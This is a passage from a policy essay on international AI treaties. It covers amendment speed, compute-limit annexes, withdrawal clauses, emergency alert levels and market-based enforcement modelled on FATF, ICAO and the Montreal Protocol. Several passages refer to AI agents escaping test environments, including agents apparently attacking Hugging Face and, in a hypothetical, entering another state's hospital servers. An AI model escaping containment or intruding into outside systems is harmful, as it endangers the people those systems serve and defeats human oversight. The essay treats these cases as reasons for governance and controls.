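Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about one new version every three months. Its competitors moved at a similar speed, and the pace did not slow later in 2026. The last column of the table shows how many new versions one developer would release at that rate in the time governments took to change a rule.

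| Change | Months from event to adoption | Months from adoption to effect | New model versions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment, 1990 | – | 8 | 3 |
| Chemical list after Salisbury | 21 | 6 | 9 |
| Port security code after 11 September | 15 | 19 | 11 |
| Aircraft tracking after MH370 | 20 | 36 | 19 |
| Ozone amendment, 1990 (ratification) | – | 25 | 8 |
| ICAO Council seats, 2016 (ratification) | – | 116 | 39 |

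The figures for the ozone and Council changes leave out the preparation before the vote, so the changes took longer than the figures show. Not every new model requires a new rule, but a procedure that takes two or three years from start to finish would usually produce rules for models that companies had already replaced.

Most of the time governments spent changing the chemical list passed before the vote, including more than seven months before anyone filed a proposal. An AI treaty could avoid much of this delay by having experts review the rules on a fixed schedule and letting them propose changes themselves.

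### What the four procedures share

All four fields have a treaty that rarely changes, more flexible technical rules, experts who advise on those rules, and a default that treats a state's silence as acceptance. They differ most in whether a state can opt out. Shipping and aviation allow it, though other countries can then refuse to recognise the state's certificates. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties do not, because one country that kept producing CFCs or nerve agents could undo much of what the others had achieved.

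AI rules would include both kinds. Other states lose little if one state uses a different form for incident reports. But if a state opts out of a limit on training, developers have a reason to move there, so that limit should bind every party or none.

### What could go in an AI annex

The treaty itself could require that AI agents under test be unable to reach outside computers. An annex would cover cables, ports and traffic records, and the parties could revise it when agents found a new way out. An annex would also suit the questions that determine whether a company must report an incident, the severity scale, and the tests a model must pass. Engineers can judge whether a test still measures what it should, and a better test does not usually favour one country.

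Limits on training computation need frequent changes. If the treaty adopted Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations and training methods kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, the limit would have to halve every eight months to stay equally strict. If the parties took 34 months to lower it, the time between the September 11 attacks and the port security code taking effect, companies could by then legally train models that would have required 19 times the permitted computation when the limit was set.

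The annex could avoid a series of votes by halving the limit automatically every eight months unless the parties vote to keep it unchanged. Experts would measure how fast training methods were improving and correct the schedule to match. The limit would also need a floor. After five years, it would be below 10²² operations, a level that Scher and colleagues would leave unrestricted because ordinary businesses and researchers work there.

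However, changing a numerical limit can be as political as imposing a ban. If a lower limit affects a country's only frontier developer, that country's government will not regard the change as technical. The treaty could therefore let the parties change the limit by up to a factor of ten through the annex and require ratification for larger changes.

The annex should leave out questions that governments will want to decide for themselves, such as whether military laboratories are covered, whether foreign inspectors may enter a site, who pays and how votes are weighted. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly excludes the rules on challenge inspections and the main rules on protecting confidential information from its fast procedure for changing annexes. Governments would be less willing to join an AI treaty if a committee could later widen inspectors' access to model weights.

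### How treaties end or relax

Parties may also want to loosen a rule, for example once researchers can show that a class of models is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight arms control and environmental agreements handle this. None specifies when the parties will have achieved their aim and can end the treaty. They mostly cover what happens if a state wants to leave before then.

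Several nuclear treaties let a party withdraw, usually on three or six months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Other parties can dispute whether it has left, as they still do with North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of battleships, was to end for all parties two years after any one of them gave notice, which Japan did in 1934. If a treaty contains no exit clause, a party generally cannot withdraw without the others' consent unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.

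Finke then looked for a condition under which the parties to an AI agreement could raise a limit on training. Every candidate has a weakness. An expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final months preparing to train much larger models as soon as the limit expires. A long period without AI accidents might show only that the limit was working, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an accident. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might not accept its view of the risks. Finke rates progress in safety and preparedness as the most accurate condition, although nobody has yet defined it precisely enough to write into a treaty.

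The paper therefore proposes postponing the question. The limit would take effect immediately and last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on the fastest construction of a data centre so far, which took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to compete and started building a data centre, a party with a longer notice period might still be bound by the limit when the outsider began training. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up.

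A four-month notice period for withdrawal protects the departing state more than the remaining members. A leading AI power already has its data centres and could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. The other members would have only four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare for its departure, which is barely longer than the gap between two model releases. If the departing state had to keep admitting inspectors during the notice period, the others could at least find out whether it had started early.

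The five-year term has a similar weakness. A party that wants the limit to end can refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Delay would therefore help the states that wanted to abolish a restriction, whereas under Security Council Resolution 678 it helped those that wanted to keep a power in force. If the parties believe the danger is as serious as Finke assumes, they could reverse the default, so that the limit continues until a two-thirds majority votes to relax it, although fewer states would sign on those terms.

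### States that did not agree to the new rule

Fast amendment procedures weaken the principle that a state is bound only by what it has accepted. Defenders usually reply that each state accepted the procedure when it joined the treaty. This is a good answer for rules on lifeboats and chemical formulas, because a government could roughly imagine future versions of those rules when it ratified. It is less convincing for AI, since a parliament that approves a treaty in 2027 cannot know what a "technical" change will mean for its economy in 2032.

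A state's silence is also weak evidence that it agrees. A large foreign ministry can study a proposal within 90 days, but a small one may miss the deadline because its only specialist is working on something else. An AI treaty could pay for shared legal and technical advice for such governments, and let a state request one extension.

National courts may also resist. Each year, members of the Montreal Protocol decide how much of the pesticide methyl bromide countries may still use for purposes considered critical. In 2006 a US federal appeals court refused to enforce one of these decisions as American law, partly because doing so would have let an international body make law without Congress. The members' decision was not a formal adjustment, but the judges' concern would apply to many AI annexes.

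Every fast procedure therefore depends on national law that can keep up. When the OPCW listed the new nerve agents, Australia still had to amend its own regulations. It did so by the day the change took effect, and ASNO's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* records that nobody in Australia had any interest in making the chemicals. AI companies, however, will have a strong interest in the models that an annex restricts. Parliaments could let a regulator adopt annex changes directly while keeping the right to overrule it.

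### Who the experts work for

When governments accept experts' advice by default, the experts and the companies that employ them gain influence. In 2017 InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent IMO environmental meeting had business representatives in their delegations. Several of these delegations opposed strict rules on ships' emissions.

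Industry knowledge is still useful. The ozone protocol's technology panel has always included people from companies that make or use the chemicals, and they knew which substitutes worked. The parties manage conflicts of interest by requiring panel members to disclose their interests. The Chicago Convention is stricter and bars anyone with a financial interest in an international airline from representing a state on ICAO's Council.

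An expert body for AI would be harder to make independent. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or own their shares, and outside evaluators depend on the developers for access to the models. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave too few qualified people. The treaty could instead let company experts give evidence but not vote, require voting members to sell their shares, and pay those members enough to turn down industry work for a few years. Publishing the experts' reasons would also help, because other researchers could see when a recommendation did not follow from the evidence.

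### Powers for an emergency

Even the six months the chemical list took to come into effect after it was adopted would be far too long in an emergency. OpenAI's agents carried out most of their attack on Hugging Face within two days. No procedure for changing a treaty is that fast, so governments have to agree on emergency measures in advance and give someone the power to use them.

The port security code adjusts precautions to the risk through three security levels. At level 1, ships and ports take the normal precautions. A government raises the level to 2 when the risk increases and to 3 when it has credible information that an attack is probable or imminent. Each ship and port has already planned what to do at each level, so nobody has to negotiate when the level changes. If a port's level is higher than the one set by a visiting ship's flag state, the ship must move up to the port's level.

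An AI treaty could copy this closely. At level 1, developers would keep logs and monitor their agents as usual. At level 2, they would have to assign more people to monitoring and suspend the riskiest tests. At level 3, they would disconnect agents with strong hacking skills from the internet and pause certain training runs for a few days. The state that hosts a data centre could impose its level on a foreign developer using it, as a port does with a foreign ship.

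In aviation, national regulators hold the emergency powers and can ground an aircraft without a vote by ICAO's Council. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States on 13 March. The American regulator was among the last to act, although it knew the aircraft best. Other countries protected their own passengers by closing their airspace to the 737 MAX. They cannot do the same with an AI model that runs on computers in its home state, so they depend much more on that state's willingness to act.

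The treaty could reduce this dependence by letting the head of an international body raise the level for all parties. Governments would worry that a rival might use this power to hold back their companies, so it should cover only measures on an agreed list. Each use of it should apply to every developer with similar systems and expire after perhaps 14 days unless the parties renew it by a vote in which no state has a veto.

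In the hypothetical, State B cannot wait for the parties to revise an annex while agents are in its hospitals' servers. It needs an official in State A who can order the company to disconnect its computers that day. Negotiators could require every party, before any large test begins, to appoint such an official, publish a telephone number for them and give them legal authority to issue the order.

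## Making states and companies comply

A treaty can require State A to appoint an official with the power to disconnect a company's computers, but State A may still leave the post empty or quietly tell the official not to act against the country's leading AI developer. There is no international police force to make State A comply, but other states can penalize a breach or reward compliance. Some of the most successful systems do this by controlling access to a market.

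### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of the evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. This left 224 studies that had estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

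The studies measured outcomes as different as torture and trade, so the researchers converted each estimate into a Z-statistic, which compares the estimate with its margin of error. A high Z-statistic means that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, not that the effect is large. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. A few treaties were associated with harm, including the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was linked to more child labour.

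The researchers also looked for features that might make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Enforcement, where a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence such as a financial sanction or expulsion, made a measurable difference, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. The researchers had said in a published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that they would compare treaties by policy area and enforcement, so they probably did not pick these comparisons after seeing the results.

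They also found that effects were largest in studies that measured them from signature, smaller from ratification and absent from entry into force. This is harder to explain. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that governments may change their behaviour more because of the negotiations than because of the later legal duty. Nobody can impose a treaty's sanctions before it is in force, so if enforcement matters, it may work mainly because governments expect it.

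### Why the evidence is uncertain

Governments are more likely to join treaties they already expect to obey, so a treaty can look effective even if it did not change their behavior.

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how serious this problem is. They took 94 statistical analyses of subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy, and added a variable for membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT. Membership appeared to matter in 34 per cent of the analyses, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. A treaty on trade in endangered species gave similar results, including an apparent reduction in infant mortality. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

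This work appeared six years before Hoffman's review, but it casts doubt on some of the review's results. Two of the largest beneficial effects in the review, which link the GATT to less child labour and easier migration, resemble the suspicious results Chaudoin and colleagues found. Selection is a poor explanation for the weak record of other treaties, because it usually makes treaties look better than they are. It could explain part of the apparent benefit of enforcement, though, since a government that plans to cheat will avoid a treaty under which it can be punished.

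Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argue in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain those that join. The harmful effects of human rights treaties are uncertain because monitors have become stricter over the decades, so a country's record can look worse after it joins a treaty even if its conduct has not changed.

The review therefore gives some reason to prefer treaties with enforcement, but it does not show what kind of enforcement would work for AI. Three systems that enforce rules through access to markets are more informative, because they show what governments did once they faced a penalty.

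### Airlines from countries with weak regulators

ICAO audits national aviation authorities, not airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, qualified inspectors and a proper procedure for licensing airlines, and ICAO publishes the results. If a country cannot oversee its airlines safely, ICAO can issue a public warning called a significant safety concern, but it has no power to ground airlines.

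Governments with large markets enforce ICAO's standards by restricting foreign airlines' access. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign regulators meet the standards. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Since 2006 the European Union has published a list of banned airlines, and it can ban a single airline or every airline that a country has licensed.

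ICAO issued a warning about Thailand in June 2015, and the United States downgraded the country's rating that December. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025.

Indonesia took longer to improve. The European Union banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 after a series of accidents, readmitted the first few in 2009 and cleared the last in June 2018. In 2014, Indonesia still met only about 45 per cent of ICAO's audit requirements. By 2017 it met about 80 per cent. The ban protected European passengers immediately, but Indonesia took about a decade to get a properly functioning regulator. Negotiators of an AI treaty should not expect a ban to fix a weak regulator any faster, even if it gets a dangerous system off the market within days.

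### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, but most of the world's governments have agreed to follow its 40 recommendations.

FATF or one of its regional partners first sends experts from other countries to evaluate a government's laws and how well they work in practice. Under FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a government can fail by scoring low on six or more of 11 outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. It then has a year to correct the problems before FATF considers listing it. If it doesn't, FATF may agree an action plan with it and put the country on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. To leave the list, the government must complete all or nearly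 all of the plan, and inspectors must confirm during a visit that the reforms are under way and likely to last.

FATF can put countries that do not cooperate on its "black list". It then asks governments to make their banks examine business with those countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures. In October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, with countermeasures against the first two, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

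U4, an anti-corruption research centre, points out that the grey list carries no formal sanctions. The list works because banks fear their own regulators. In 2024 the Canadian bank TD agreed to pay about $3 billion in the United States for failing to stop money laundering. After a penalty like that, a bank may decide that customers in a grey-listed country are not worth the risk.

Estimates of the damage vary. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a drop of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from the adjustments banks make in anticipation of it. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the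 first estimate is equivalent to $1.9 billion and the second to between $325 million and $650 million. Several earlier studies found little or no effect.

Only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returns after a country leaves the list, according to Lagarda and Verastegui, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The lasting loss makes the threat of listing stronger, but it also harms countries that have already reformed.

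According to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*, FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions by October 2024 and removed 85 from its lists after reforms. That is an impressive record for an organisation without a treaty, but it is much less clear that the reforms reduced crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measured money moving through banks, not money laundering, and they cite research suggesting that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

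### Trade limits and money for the ozone treaty

The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol worried that factories making CFCs would move to countries outside it. They therefore agreed to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to non-members starting in 1993. They also banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans only by proving that it met the treaty's targets.

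The Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave exporters a reason to join, and South Korea did so in 1992. The limits were not enough to persuade China and India, which expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator and did not want to pay extra for CFC substitutes. In 1990 the richer members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to help cover that cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

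The fund pays only the additional cost of complying. If a factory needs $3 million to convert its production line but would have spent $1 million on new machinery anyway, the fund covers the other $2 million. The fund has a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026, and donors and recipients hold equal numbers of seats on its committee. Developing countries also had ten more years to phase out CFCs.

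Every UN member has joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Some of the early progress would have happened without the protocol. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries' cuts in the late 1980s were in their own interest. That argument is much less plausible for poorer countries, which waited for the money.

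Cheating still occurred. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical that countries had officially stopped producing, had been rising for several years. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Air samples had revealed cheating that was missing from the official reports, but there is no comparable way to detect a secret AI test.

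### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to AI, proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to license developers, large data centres and training runs above a certain size, perhaps 10²⁴ operations. It would also have to show that it could enforce its rules.

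Countries in the system would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries, or goods made with the help of those products. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. In the strongest version, a country could keep its own certificate only by imposing these restrictions on uncertified countries. Punishing another state usually hurts the government that does it, so governments hope that someone else will. This rule would give them a stronger reason to act, because a country that failed to impose the restrictions would lose its certificate and face them itself.

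National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets than under a system modelled on the IAEA. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest version of their proposal would be harder to start and could unravel if a few important markets left. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

If State A's regulator had ignored repeated escapes from test environments, the organisation could suspend State A's certificate. The company would then lose foreign customers, and State A's data centres would lose access to new chips. These penalties would not remove the agents from State B's servers, but the threat of them would have given State A a reason to supervise the company before the test. State B could not exert such pressure alone unless its market was very large.

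The import ban looks too broad for 2026. Companies now use AI to write software, design products and answer customers, so almost any product or service might include some work by an uncertified model. Customs officers can turn away a refrigerator containing CFCs, but they cannot tell which model helped design it. A ban limited to AI models, cloud services and agents sold directly to customers would be much easier to enforce.

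Certification would also have to be faster than in finance. FATF's current round of evaluations will take nearly six years. At the rate of recent years, one developer could release about 24 model versions in that time. An AI body could review countries every year and reopen a certificate after any serious incident.

### Who could enforce certification in 2026

The United States has the most leverage over chips because its companies design most of the advanced ones. It has restricted their export to China since 2022, though it has loosened some limits and tightened others. Since 19 November 2026, it has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its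 major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cooperate, since Taiwan hosts the main chip manufacturer and the Netherlands hosts that manufacturer's most important supplier.

But a threat works only if compliance ends it. The United States restricts chip exports to slow China's progress, so China could not regain access by supervising its developers better. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. China might therefore gain nothing by becoming certified.

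The bargain is more realistic for other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that capped chip exports to most of the world and let governments raise their cap by agreeing to American security conditions. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The system would have been purely American, and Washington could have changed its standards alone, but the rule shows that a government was prepared to trade chips for supervision.

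Cutting off chip sales also puts pressure on a country slowly, because the country still has all the chips it bought before. A grounded airline, by contrast, loses money the next day.

Access to models gives less leverage than it did in 2023, because many capable Chinese models have public weights. A country that lost access to American models could download a Chinese one and run it on chips it already owned. American companies use these models too. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash as users and warned that removing the models later could take years, according to The Record. If China were uncertified, the United States would have to make its own companies stop using Chinese models, which becomes harder the longer they rely on them.

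The strongest closed models still come from a few American companies, so countries that want them have a reason to meet American conditions. Other governments have much less leverage over the United States. The European Union is the most plausible enforcer because it can restrict a general-purpose model's access to its market. But doing so would hurt the EU if European businesses relied on the model and had no good replacement.

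### Who gets listed and who pays

These systems seldom hurt powerful countries. FATF decides by consensus, so its members would have to agree to list one of their own. In 2016 its evaluators found the United States non-compliant with four recommendations, including one on identifying the real owners of companies. American enforcement was strong in other areas, and the country never came close to being put on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but has put it on neither list, despite Ukraine's requests.

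The FATF has grey-listed some large economies, including two of its own members, South Africa and Türkiye. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025), from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, records South Africa's removal. But a similar system for AI has to be able to judge the United States and China above all, because their companies build most frontier models. Otherwise it will mainly supervise countries that pose much less danger.

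Poorer countries have borne much of the burden in finance. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) reported that more than half of the grey-listed countries were in sub-Saharan Africa. FATF (2024) had already announced new criteria for its next round of evaluations, which focus on FATF members, rich countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It will normally leave out the least developed countries and expects to list about half as many low-capacity countries. On the list that the compliance company Shufti published after four removals in October 2026, only four of the 18 countries were in sub-Saharan Africa.

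An AI body should adopt a similar rule from the start and concentrate on countries that host large data centres or frontier developers. Otherwise, cloud companies could do what banks did and refuse customers throughout a poor country because checking them individually costs too much.

Listing puts less pressure on countries that are already isolated. Lagarda and Verastegui find that grey-listing hurts most in economies open to foreign trade and capital. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years and have little of that access left to lose.

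The most serious risk for AI is probably that governments will comply only on paper, passing laws they don't use effectively. In 2022 FATF reported that 76 per cent of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that far fewer used them effectively. A government could likewise pass a good AI law, open an office and never stop a test. Inspectors could make this harder by running drills. They might send the regulator a realistic report of an escaped agent at night, without warning, and time how long the regulator took to reach the company and have the right computers disconnected.

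### Help and access as rewards

Penalties also do little for a government that wants to comply but lacks the staff. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and other countries donated courses. Trager and colleagues propose that the AI organisation monitor companies for governments that ask it to, while those governments impose any penalties. This would cost a small country less than building its own testing laboratory, and the country could no longer use a lack of staff as an excuse for not complying.

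Richer countries could cover the additional cost of supervision in poorer countries, such as inspectors' salaries and secure testing equipment, through a fund modelled on the ozone fund. They could also offer certified countries cheap computing time, which many poorer governments want more than safety rules. Providing it from a shared data centre abroad would be better than shipping chips to the country, because the provider could suspend access if the government stopped complying.

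Payments can encourage the activity they are meant to stop. Under the climate treaties, companies earned so much from destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making a refrigerant, that some factories had a reason to produce more of it. An AI fund that paid governments to close risky test sites could encourage them to open some first. It would be safer to pay for inspectors and drills, and to release each instalment only after someone independent had checked the results.

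Money of this kind would not persuade China or the United States, which can pay for their own inspectors. China might accept outside checks in return for advanced chips, but supplying them would strengthen the United States' main competitor. The United States would agree only if it valued knowing how Chinese developers run their tests more than the lead it gets from withholding the chips, and its export policy in 2026 suggests that it does not.
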